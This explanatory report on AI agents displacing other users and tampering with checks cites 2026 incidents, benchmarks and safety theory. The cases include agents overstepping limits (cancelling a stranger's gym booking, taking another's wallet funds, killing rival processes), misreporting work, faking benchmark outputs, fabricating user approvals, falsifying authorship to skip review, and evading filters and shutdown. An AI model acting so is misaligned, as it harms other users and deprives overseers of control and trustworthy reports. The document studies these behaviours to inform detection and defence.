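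The load may fall to 39 in each case. If a controller learns prices by trial and error and is rewarded only for staying under the limit, its reward doesn't favor one case over another. It would learn only which prices make people use less. Paying volunteers is intended demand response, but the higher price can shift the burden onto people who never agreed to it and can't easily avoid it. Designers who know this and use the higher price anyway are tolerating that shift.

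Paying consumers to yield by using less electricity also gives them an incentive to only appear to use less. The grid operator can't observe what a customer would have used, so it compares actual use with a baseline, an estimate of normal use. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, inflated its baseline. The mill usually met nearly all of its electricity needs, about 95 megawatts, with its own generator. In July 2007, during the five days when New England's grid operator was measuring its baseline, the mill turned the generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid for $120,000. It then returned the generator to its normal output and claimed the drop in grid purchases as a reduction.

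New measurements should have gradually corrected the inflated baseline. But the baseline generally stayed fixed as long as the operator accepted the mill's daily offers to reduce load, and the mill almost always made those offers at the lowest allowed value. This went on for over six months. Other customers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened, of which Rumford received $2.84 million. The mill actually added load to the grid during the five days of measurement, in the same hours of the day when the programme was supposed to reduce it. The company admitted these facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. It agreed to repayment and a $10 million civil penalty, but FERC accepted only $200,000 beyond the repayment because the company was bankrupt.

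The scheme was check tampering, like raising the limit on the cluster, because the baseline was wrong even though the meter was accurate. People planned it on a consultant's advice, so it isn't direct evidence of what machines learn. However, Rumford's receipts were roughly $21,000 per working day, against a cost of $24,000 on each of the first five days, so a controller that ran the generator for profit would gain from the same plan if its discount factor were above about 0.88 per working day.

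Grid operators still have trouble establishing who caused a reduction in load. In April 2026, according to Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See*, the commission imposed a $722 million penalty on American Efficient. The company had collected roughly half a billion dollars for energy savings that the commission found it had not owned, controlled or caused. The dispute was about efficiency savings, not an inflated baseline, but a controller that collects payments for lower load would raise the same difficulty.

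## Language-model agents that pushed other users aside

A self-driving car can make another driver yield only by how it drives, and an internet sender can crowd others only by how fast it sends. A language-model agent can run any command its account permits, so on a shared machine it may have every option in the cluster example, including cancelling Ana's job. Several such agents pushed other users aside in 2026. The evidence ranges from companies' reports on their own models to a single post by a user, and in some cases the agent had nothing to gain by waiting.

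### A gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, built an agent to book gym classes. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the incident to 30 April 2026 and includes the opening of Bird's post about it. He wrote that the classes filled up fast and that he had tired of refreshing the booking page.

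Bird was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether it could move him up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, which draws on reporting by ABC Australia, the agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone's reservation. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and told Bird that he had "moved from #4 to #3 already". When Bird asked it to put the person back, it replied that it couldn't.

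Someone on a waiting list moves up when people ahead drop out, much as the cluster's load falls when jobs finish. The agent displaced one of those people by making them drop out. Bird's request contributed to this, since nobody can move up unless somebody ahead leaves or loses their position. Taken literally, he had asked for three people to lose out, although he plainly didn't want that.

The agent may not have been trying to shorten the list, though the person who lost the place was equally badly off either way. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, notes that the agent described the removal as part of testing what it could do. But it could have run the same test on someone behind Bird, if there was anyone, without changing his position. It also reported his change in position as progress.

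Bird's account is first-hand, but he has since deleted the post. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes him as saying the bot was "not malicious" but "helpful."

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that Aikido, a security firm, tried to reproduce the case by giving the same model and software a simulated gym with similar flaws. In nine of ten runs, the agent got around the limit on how far ahead members could book. In two, it also cancelled another simulated member's reservation. This makes Bird's story more credible, but ten runs give only a rough rate. The 95% confidence interval for the cancellation rate is about 3% to 56%.

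The agent broke the booking limit much more often than it cancelled anyone's place. In a class that always fills up, booking three weeks early takes a place from someone who follows the rules, although it looks less harmful than a cancellation because no particular person loses a reservation.

### A wallet that belonged to somebody else

Putting a program, known as a contract, on the Ethereum blockchain requires a fee. Developers practise on a test network called Sepolia, where they pay the fee in tokens that have no market value. On 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model had to update a trading app and put working contracts on Sepolia, but it didn't have enough tokens. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that it turned to other people's wallets after failing to get free tokens.

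According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the agent wrote a script to look for accounts with public recovery phrases, which work like passwords. It paid the fee from one of these accounts, completed the task and left this out of its final report. AiSeek's *OpenAI Internal Model Uses Someone Else’s Funds on Sepolia Without Permission* (2026) adds that the agent checked 362 addresses and that the task was part of the model's training. OpenAI learned of the incident 91 days later, on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to older records.

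The precondition was having enough tokens for the fee, and the agent met it by taking tokens that someone else could have used. This case differs from the cluster case because the wallet wasn't a shared resource with rules for its use, and because the owner lost nothing of market value. The wallet's recovery phrase was public, which made the tokens easy to take but didn't give the agent permission to take them.

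As in the earlier arithmetic on waiting, the agent tried the legitimate route first and took what it needed only when that failed. An agent that weighed its chances would do the same as the probability of getting free tokens approached zero. One case can't show that this agent made such a calculation. It could also have stopped and reported that it had too few tokens, which would have left the task unfinished.

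The evidence for this incident is good because OpenAI had the records and was reporting on its own model. OpenAI's safety report on the model family involved, *GPT-5.6*, also describes a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The incident happened during training, so if the grader checked only whether the contracts worked, the agent would have received full reward for using the wallet, and training would have made it more likely to do something similar again.

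### Agents that killed one another's processes

The case most like the cluster comes from the safety report, or system card, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. A slight fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many of the agents killed the others in their directory and tried to avoid being killed themselves, for example by disguising their processes.

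Killing another agent would free some of the shared request allowance, just as cancelling Ana's job frees capacity. But it would also stop that agent from overwriting shared files, or remove what looked like a leftover copy of the first agent's own program. Some of the agents wrote scripts to kill "duplicate" processes, which suggests that they mistook the other agents for copies. On most machines a stray duplicate is a fault, and an engineer is usually right to remove it.

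The agents also misjudged why their processes kept being terminated. Some concluded that an automatic filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary. As far as such an agent knows, it is trying to evade a safety measure rather than competing with anyone, which is worrying for a different reason.

Anthropic observed this once. Many agents took part, but their number adds less evidence than it seems to, because copies of a model in the same situation tend to do the same thing. In a separate Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose exactly the same name for a code branch. Twenty copies of Mythos 5 killing their neighbours in one faulty directory may therefore be little more evidence than two.

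One user also posted in June 2026 that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had cancelled two sibling GPU runs. This would match the cluster example almost exactly, but it rests on one person's post. If the runs were siblings, they also probably belonged to the same user, who could decide which mattered most.

### Three agents, three languages and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes a more systematic study of conflict, modelled on something its researchers had seen in real use. In each episode, they started three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. They asked each copy to convert the same Python backend (the server side of an application) to a different programming language, without mentioning the other two copies. They ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for four hours.

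All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They repeatedly stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of accounts and disguised some of their own code as another agent's work. The researchers classed each episode by how it ended. In a settlement by force, one agent won by locking the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to continue. A truce required all three agents to agree.

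| Model | How its episodes ended | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Many unresolved after four hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Many unresolved after four hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled | Mostly within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled, in some cases by force first and then by truce | Mostly within two hours |
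| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some cases after force | Mostly within two hours |

For Mythos 5, 98% means 117 or 118 of the 120 episodes. That is a large improvement over the models from earlier in the year, but it measures only how the conflicts ended. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before settling the matter constructively. On the cluster, an agent that killed Ana's job at ten o'clock, apologised at eleven and agreed to share the machine from then on would count as having reached a truce, even though Ana had lost nine hours of work.

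Agents also reached some truces without consulting their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language made the application run best, and the losers gave up their tasks. The agent converting the backend to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Even with fair criteria, the losers were abandoning their users' instructions because of a contest the users hadn't agreed to. In other successful episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. That is closer to the standard Xie and colleagues set for resource conflicts, though it came after the damage.

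It isn't clear why Mythos 5 did so much better. A user of the forum LessWrong who shared the study, in a post also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, could not tell whether the cooperation had emerged by itself or Anthropic had trained for it. Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training can push agents toward cooperation or away from it. Anderson suggests that overeager agents may turn subtle mistakes into serious conflicts, even in settings that ought to be cooperative, and that competitive training might make agents exploit their rivals.

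A simulated competition between vending-machine businesses offers some support for this. Earlier Claude models lied to rivals and formed cartels in it. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and Anderson recounts that the behaviour disappeared from Opus 4.8 once Anthropic removed that training. Some of it returned in Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. In Anthropic's published results, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. The instructions in that test said that only the most profitable agents would stay in operation. The same model nearly always made peace over a shared backend but was willing to dominate a rival when its instructions rewarded it for winning, so its truce rate in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

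### A queue with 2.4 million requests

The migration experiment had no capacity limit, but in another experiment in Anthropic's August study, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other means of coordinating, they quickly set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

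These agents could push other users aside without cancelling anything. Suppose five agents want the next free slot, and it goes to whichever request arrives first after it opens. If each asks once a minute, each has a one in five chance. If one starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 1,800 requests a minute while the others send four in total, and its chance rises to 99.8%. The others can restore their chances only by doing the same. Once they all do, each is back to one in five, and the system must handle 9,000 requests a minute.

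Every agent in that example technically waits for a free slot before running a job, and none touches anybody else's work. A log of cancelled jobs would therefore show no displacement, even though one fast agent among slow ones could take nearly every slot.

The figures don't show how much work the agents lost because of the flood of requests. If the system could never have accepted more than 117 jobs, the flood wasted requests but no capacity. Some jobs failed because of the flood if refusing requests used up bandwidth. A second run with the same jobs but slower requests could distinguish these cases. Anthropic also gives totals for only one run, which may have been extreme. Its researchers suggest giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, but add that whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

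### How often agents do this

Anthropic monitors most of its internal traffic, including tests, and reports that Mythos 5 got around restrictions to reach some version of a user's goal in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response by the model, and agents often produce many in a session. If a typical session had 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of sessions. Conflicts between agents that shared a workspace were rarer still, and the mathematics incident was the only example.

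The same report describes a test of how often models act destructively when coding. Researchers collected internal sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive without proper permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step and let several models continue from there for up to eight actions. Another model simulated most of the computer's responses, and a judge model scored what the agent did. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, but its destructive actions tended to have wider effects, for instance on a shared database instead of local code. Both were worse than Opus 4.8.

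Anthropic stresses that destructive behaviour was rare in absolute terms and that it flagged only 1–2% of sessions. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether these were ordinary sessions or the continued ones. The rate would be fairly high for ordinary sessions, since a company with 10,000 a day would see 100 to 200 with a destructive action. It would be reassuring for the continued sessions, because the researchers had chosen situations in which an agent had already gone wrong. The figure also covers all kinds of destruction, most of which may have had nothing to do with another user's share of a resource.

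An overall rate also combines two things that are worth keeping apart:

share of sessions with displacement = share of sessions with a conflict × share of conflicts in which the agent displaces somebody

Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a conflict over capacity, and the agent displaces somebody in half of those. Displacement would then occur in only 0.05% of sessions, and a monitor would rate it as very rare, but half of the users in Ana's position would lose their work. The mathematics incident looked similar, with few occasions for conflict but many agents that killed their neighbours when one arose.

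The share of sessions with a conflict is also likely to grow as people run more agents on the same machines. Two agents on a machine form one pair that could conflict, while ten form 45. An agent with the same habits could therefore displace others much more often next year than this year.

### What METR's catalogue leaves out

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is the largest collection of cases with severity scores. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each incident for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five incidents involved both.

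The 57% is a share of the incidents METR catalogued, so it doesn't show how often misbehaving agents deceive somebody. METR chose 18 of the incidents from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating. It kept those that seemed most interesting in a quick review, which presumably favoured deceptive cases. Another 24 came from public documents that METR searched with the help of a language model: 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half the catalogue therefore concerns one company's models, probably more because Anthropic publishes a lot than because its models behave badly. Companies that took part in METR's assessment of February to March 2026 shared the remaining two anonymously.

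## Making the check pass while the condition stays unmet

An agent can change the check and leave the condition unmet, as the cleaning robot did when it covered dirt with a rug. The agents that cancelled a gym booking or killed rival processes changed the condition itself. If the agent on the cluster changed only the check, Ana's job would keep running, but the agent's own job would overload the machine.

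### Sensor, stored value and threshold

The administrators care about the real load, but their software can only act on a number. As the software applies it, the rule is

start the job if observed load ≤ 60

A test like this is a gate. A sensor measures the load, the software stores the reading, and the gate compares the stored value with a threshold. An agent can corrupt any of these steps while the real load stays at 75.

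| Point of failure | What the gate compares | How long the change lasts | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 60 with 60 | Until somebody repairs the sensor | Every gate and display that uses the sensor |
| Stored value | 60 with 60 | Until the next reading replaces it | Anything that uses the same record |
| Threshold | 75 with 75 | Until somebody restores the limit | Nothing else, and the displayed load stays accurate |

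A stored value can also be wrong without tampering. If the software takes a reading every ten minutes, an agent may start its job based on a nine-minute-old reading of 58, although the load has since risen to 75. The agent has followed the rule as written. An agent that deliberately waits for such moments is gaming the check without altering anything.

Cancelling other people's work takes more effort the further the load is over the limit, whereas faking the reading takes the same effort at 61 units as at 90. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 of reward for each unit it cancels, 0.5 for overwriting the stored reading and 2 for raising the limit. For a single job that would require cancelling 15 units, it loses least by overwriting the reading, at 0.5 compared with 1.5 for cancelling. But a new reading soon replaces the false one, and other users soon fill the space that a cancellation frees, so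 the agent has to repeat either action for its next job, while it only has to raise the limit once. Over five jobs, it therefore loses least by raising the limit, at 2 compared with 2.5 for overwriting the reading and 7.5 for cancelling.

Altering the sensor might take more effort, say 3 units, but it gives a false reading to every gate that depends on it. An agent that has to pass two gates repeatedly would need 4 units of effort to raise both limits. These figures depend on permissions. If only administrators can edit the limit, the agent may find it easier to cancel jobs.

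Tampering also frees no capacity, so the agent's own job has to survive the overload. The finished job is worth 9.5 after discounting. Cancelling is worth 8, and overwriting the reading is worth 9.5 × (1 − q) − 0.5, where q is the chance that the overload crashes the agent's job. Cancelling is therefore worth more when q is above about 10.5%. This calculation doesn't include the chance that the overload crashes Ana's job.

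### The theory of input tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a theory of this problem for rewards. The program that computes an agent's reward usually has access only to an observation of the world, not to the world itself. In slightly simplified notation,

observation = f(state, Θ)

where Θ (theta) covers whatever determines how the relevant facts appear in the observation. Some variation in Θ is harmless, since a robot that turns its head will see something different. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes Θ outside the range the designers intended.

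Their example is a small grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. It can see only four cells at a time. Visiting one particular cell adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having pushed anything. In a causal influence diagram, the path is

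action → Θ → observation → reward

so an ordinary reinforcement learner may have an incentive to tamper.

An agent has less incentive to falsify an observation it shares with the reward program, because it would also lose information it needs for planning. If they use different observations, the agent can corrupt the reward program's and still plan from its own. This is a realistic danger on the cluster, where an agent that can list the running jobs doesn't need the load meter to know the load, so it loses nothing by making the meter wrong.

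Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the reward program from tampering with its inputs. In their terms, altering the cluster's sensor or stored value is input tampering, and raising the threshold is closer to rewriting the reward program.

One proposed remedy for input tampering is to make the reward depend on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, so that the agent is rewarded only for a course of action known to complete the task. Such a reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who knew that policy could usually just program it. Another remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a diamond to its own lens still believes that the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward. This works only if the reward program can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations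 sometimes reveal whether it is making progress.

A gate differs from a reward in where it sits on the path. On the cluster, the path is

action → reading → permission to run → finished job → reward

The final reward can be accurate, since the agent really does finish its job, so correcting the reward's inputs would not remove the incentive to falsify the reading. The agent also gains nothing by falsifying the reading more than the gate requires. An agent rewarded for low readings would have an incentive to keep the reading at zero all day, which somebody would probably notice, but an agent facing a gate needs a reading of 60 for only a moment.

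The belief-based remedy partly works for gates. A gate that opened only if the agent believed the load was 60 or less would stop an agent that had falsified the meter, but not one that had cancelled Ana's job, because that agent would correctly believe the load was 60.

### Watering tomatoes

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test problems from 2017, contains a well-known version of input tampering. An agent is supposed to water tomato plants, and its reward depends on how many appear to be watered. The grid also contains a bucket that makes every tomato look watered to the agent. A second, hidden score measures what the agent actually achieves.

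Here, the agent and the reward rely on the same observation, but this does little to weaken the incentive to tamper with it. Tampering also stops the agent from seeing which tomatoes are dry, but the agent doesn't need to know that if it collects reward for as long as they look watered.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested four language models on this task, each for 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. The models received the grid as text, along with their last four observations and moves. The prompt identified the model's symbol and listed the possible moves (up, down, left and right). It didn't mention the goal, the reward or safety, so that the models wouldn't recognise the test and imitate good behaviour.

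| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models had an observed reward well above their hidden score, which the researchers consider consistent with exploiting the observation. The fourth model's observed reward and hidden score were the same, and it watered the most tomatoes, though it reached only a third of the maximum.

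This is weak evidence that the models were trying to tamper. Nobody had told them that tomatoes mattered or that a reward existed, so a model could have walked onto the bucket out of curiosity. GPT-5-mini's observed reward is also only about a quarter of the maximum, which suggests that it didn't settle on the bucket as a strategy. Bad scores, like good ones, can also come from misunderstandings. The researchers found that in another task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on safety by walking straight into an interruption tile that it had mistaken for something to collect.

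They used a boat-racing task, not the tomato task, to test whether missing instructions explained such gaps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without that instruction, so a capable model can sometimes infer the goal from the grid. A similar comparison on the tomato task would be more informative than the existing scores.

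The researchers tested their fixes on other tasks, so the results don't show whether the fixes would keep an agent away from the bucket. They trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on four of the gridworlds. The gridworld most relevant to gates penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. The trained models took the shortcut when the supervisor was away, and giving them a longer history or finer feedback on individual steps didn't help. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. A bonus for varied output had no effect when small and made the models incoherent when ten times larger. In the largest model, the observed reward reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25, although that run ended before training had fully settled.

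### Ordinary and hardened environments

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as agents on work closer to that of the cluster, and described each task to them in full. The agents had to clean data, investigate logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged datasets. Some tasks formed chains of up to seven steps, each needing the previous step's output.

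Those chains contain gates that let an agent continue only if the earlier work exists. In one episode, a checker looked for a model file and three performance figures in a report. DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied an empty file and invented the figures. The checker passed them, and only a separate recomputation exposed the fakes. This is tampering with a stored value, since the record described work that the agent hadn't done. Faked or skipped steps of this kind made up 31% of the exploits in the benchmark. Changes to the evaluation itself, such as edits to a scoring script, made up another 19%. Many of the rest involved reading answers left accessible to the agent, which is cheating but doesn't alter the check.

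The ordinary environment followed common practice, with grading scripts and other task data in the agent's workspace. Thaman then hardened it in four ways, separately and together.

| Environment | Share of runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| Intermediate outputs vary unpredictably between runs | 5.2% |
| Each step needs separate verification | 4.4% |
| Agent can open fewer files | 4.1% |
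| Grader runs outside the agent's workspace, with protected files and strict formats | 3.8% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

The combined measures cut the share of runs containing an exploit by 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 6.6), a reduction of nearly nine tenths. Task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could evidently do most of the work without exploits. The combination did slightly better than the separate results would predict. If each measure had removed its usual share of the exploits the others left, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit.

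Part of the improvement is to be expected, because an agent can't copy from an answer file that is no longer in the workspace. The comparison shows that hardening removes opportunities, which is what administrators want, but it doesn't show that hardening makes agents less inclined to use the ones that remain.

The remaining exploit rate also depends on how hard the honest work is. Thaman made the tasks more demanding without adding shortcuts, so a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to mean much by itself, and OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. The arithmetic for the cluster would predict this pattern, because tampering saves more effort when meeting the condition takes more work. In the chains, the rate also rose sharply at the fifth step, the first at which agents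 couldn't check their own results.

The models are from 2024 and 2025. Each attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains, so small differences between them are unreliable. Fixed rules identified the exploits from logs of the agents' actions. Of 50 flagged runs checked manually, three were false alarms, and a check of 50 other runs found no missed exploits. A new kind of exploit could still escape the rules, so the remaining 0.8% is probably an underestimate.

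### A confirmation that the user never gave

Some gates require a user's agreement instead of a number, and a message from the user serves as evidence of that agreement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports an instance during internal use in which Claude Mythos 5 fabricated a user message confirming an update to an experiment, then made the update. Fabrications with possible security consequences appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. In another such case, the model made up the verification of a software package after failing to find the published value it needed for comparison.

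The false confirmation may have been an error. A language model writes by continuing text, and a user saying yes is a likely continuation of a request for approval. The model could have produced that reply and then treated it as the user's. Pilot users also reported rare cases in which Mythos 5 hallucinated a request or approval for a risky action.

But Mythos 5 can apparently fabricate things knowingly. In a separate test, it described an image it had never received. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases, and these repeatedly described the answer as fabricated. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, and the test involved an image rather than an approval. The result suggests that deliberate tampering is possible in the confirmation case, but it isn't direct evidence of it.

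A model that invents a user's yes may only be predicting the likely reply. If users approve 95% of such requests, an innocent prediction would be a yes 95% of the time. Varying how much the model's task depends on approval would be more revealing. If the model invents approvals more often when a refusal would block its task than when the answer hardly matters, and real users approve equally often in both situations, simple prediction is a poor explanation.

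Other cases look more deliberate. In one, an agent cited a supervising agent's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although both agents had acknowledged that the human had told them not to edit it. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post about the same system card, describes another case, in which Mythos 5 was helping to merge a code change that needed two approvals because an agent had written it. The model tried to falsely record the human user as the author, which would have cut the requirement to one approval. It reasoned that the user could then approve the change alone, but a permission check blocked the attempt. The model had saved this trick in its memory earlier.

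The model's intention makes little immediate difference to the owner of the experiment. The experiment changed without the user's consent, and the gate failed because it accepted text that the model could write. NIST, the US standards institute, takes a similar view of cheating in AI evaluations, saying that a valid measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on what the model meant. Intention matters more for predicting what happens next. A model that confuses its own text with a user's may do so wherever conversations are long or muddled, whereas one that fabricates approvals to finish its work is most dangerous when a refusal would seriously hinder that work.

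### Detecting false readings

Administrators can catch some tampering by measuring the same thing in two ways. A cluster running 95 units draws more power than one running 80, so a mismatch between the load meter and the power meter is worth investigating. An agent that can alter both meters could still make them match.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets to study this harder case, in which every measurement indicates success. A detector starts with trusted examples, in which the overseers understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering. It then receives a wider, unlabeled set that includes some tampering, and must distinguish cases where the outcome really occurred from cases where all the measurements were manipulated. On the cluster, the trusted examples could come from the months before the agent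 had access to the meters.

The detector can also use a language model that predicts the measurements accurately. The model may process a case differently when it predicts a reading of 60 because jobs have finished than when it predicts 60 because the meter is false. If so, the difference might be visible inside the model even when all the readings agree. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) studies a closely related idea, anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour without assuming what caused it. This is useful when nobody can list in advance the ways a reading could be falsified, but an alarm may have an innocent explanation, such as the first public holiday since the detector was installed.

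Roger and colleagues saw significant room for improvement in both the detection techniques and the datasets. Text datasets also can't show how well a detector would work against an agent that can alter live meters and has a reason to avoid being caught.

If tampering is rare, even a good detector could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent tampers with one gate in every 1,000 it passes, and a detector catches 90% of the tampering but also flags 1% of the honest passes. In 100,000 passes it would catch 90 of the 100 cases of tampering and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. The administrators could check each alarm against the power meter, if they were sure the agent couldn't alter that too. For a fabricated confirmation, there may be no independent record to check, and somebody would have to ask the user.

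## Whether impact penalties discourage displacement

The administrators could protect Ana by penalising the agent for other users' lost work, but they would have to think of every kind of loss in advance and find a way to measure it. To avoid this, designers use impact measures, which are general penalties for how far an agent's action changes the world, or the agent's own options, relative to a baseline. Such a penalty can stop the agent from cancelling Ana's job, but it can also stop the agent from asking her for room. Some versions even reward an agent for keeping other people off the cluster.

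### Baseline, deviation and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward on each step as

task reward − λ × d(new state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the new state deviates from it, and λ is the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A constraint would forbid all such changes, but a penalty of the right size lets the agent break the eggs while still stopping it from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

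Researchers have mostly used three baselines.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | On the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The load at nine this morning |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The load now if the agent had done nothing all day |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The load now if the agent had not sent its last command |

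A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach. Write ρ(x; s) for how easily the agent can reach state s from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and γᴺ if the trip takes N steps. The deviation is then

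d = average over all states s of max(0, ρ(baseline; s) − ρ(new; s))

Each state that has become harder to reach adds to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach don't reduce it. Ana's loss adds to the penalty only if the agent's model records her results as well as the load.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals where relative reachability uses states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the reward as

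R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The sum runs over n auxiliary goals. The action value Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The agent never pursues these goals, which serve only to measure how much an action changes what it could do. Designers may not know the reward function they should have written, but an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

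Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost any goal better than one about to be shut down, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage disabling the switch. The choice also matters for displacement, because cancelling Ana's job increases what the agent can do.

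### The penalty for cancelling Ana's job

Suppose the agent has one auxiliary goal, "run a job". As before, a finished job is worth 10, γ is 0.95 and capacity frees up with probability 0.1 per step. If the agent does nothing, the auxiliary goal has the value of waiting, 6.55. If it cancels 15 units of other people's work, the value rises to 9.50. The penalty is therefore

λ × |9.50 − 6.55| = 2.95λ

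If we ignore any other drawback of displacing and any penalty on later steps, cancelling is worth 9.50 − 2.95λ and waiting is worth 6.55. The two are equal when λ is 1, and the agent waits when λ is larger.

The threshold is exactly 1 because the auxiliary goal is the same as the agent's task, which makes the penalty λ times the gain from displacement. This gives AUP an advantage over a fixed penalty, which deters least when the cluster is crowded. If the chance of free capacity drops to 0.01, the gain from cancelling rises to 7.90, but the penalty rises to 7.90λ, so a λ just above 1 still deters cancelling.

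However, this calculation assumes that the agent computes the auxiliary value as if it could only wait. By definition, the auxiliary value is what the agent would get by pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as it can, and an agent that can cancel jobs now can usually cancel them one step later. Doing nothing would then delay the auxiliary goal by at most one step and leave it worth 9.07. The penalty shrinks to 0.43λ, and λ has to reach about 6.9 before the agent waits.

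Turner and colleagues found the same weakness in their shutdown example. An agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch on the first step, the penalty before weighting is only 1, because it could have disabled the switch on the second step instead. Comparing with shutdown itself would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 they used in their experiments.

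The proposed remedy is a rollout, in which the agent uses a model of the world to compare acting and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. In the shutdown example, doing nothing throughout ends with the agent switched off, so the penalty is large. On the cluster, a rollout makes things worse. After nine idle steps, the load would have fallen by itself 61% of the time, and the rest of the time the agent could still cancel jobs. The two branches therefore differ by only about 0.19, assuming that nobody else takes the space in the meantime. Rollouts help when inaction permanently removes an option, but an agent with administrator privileges can cancel jobs at any time.

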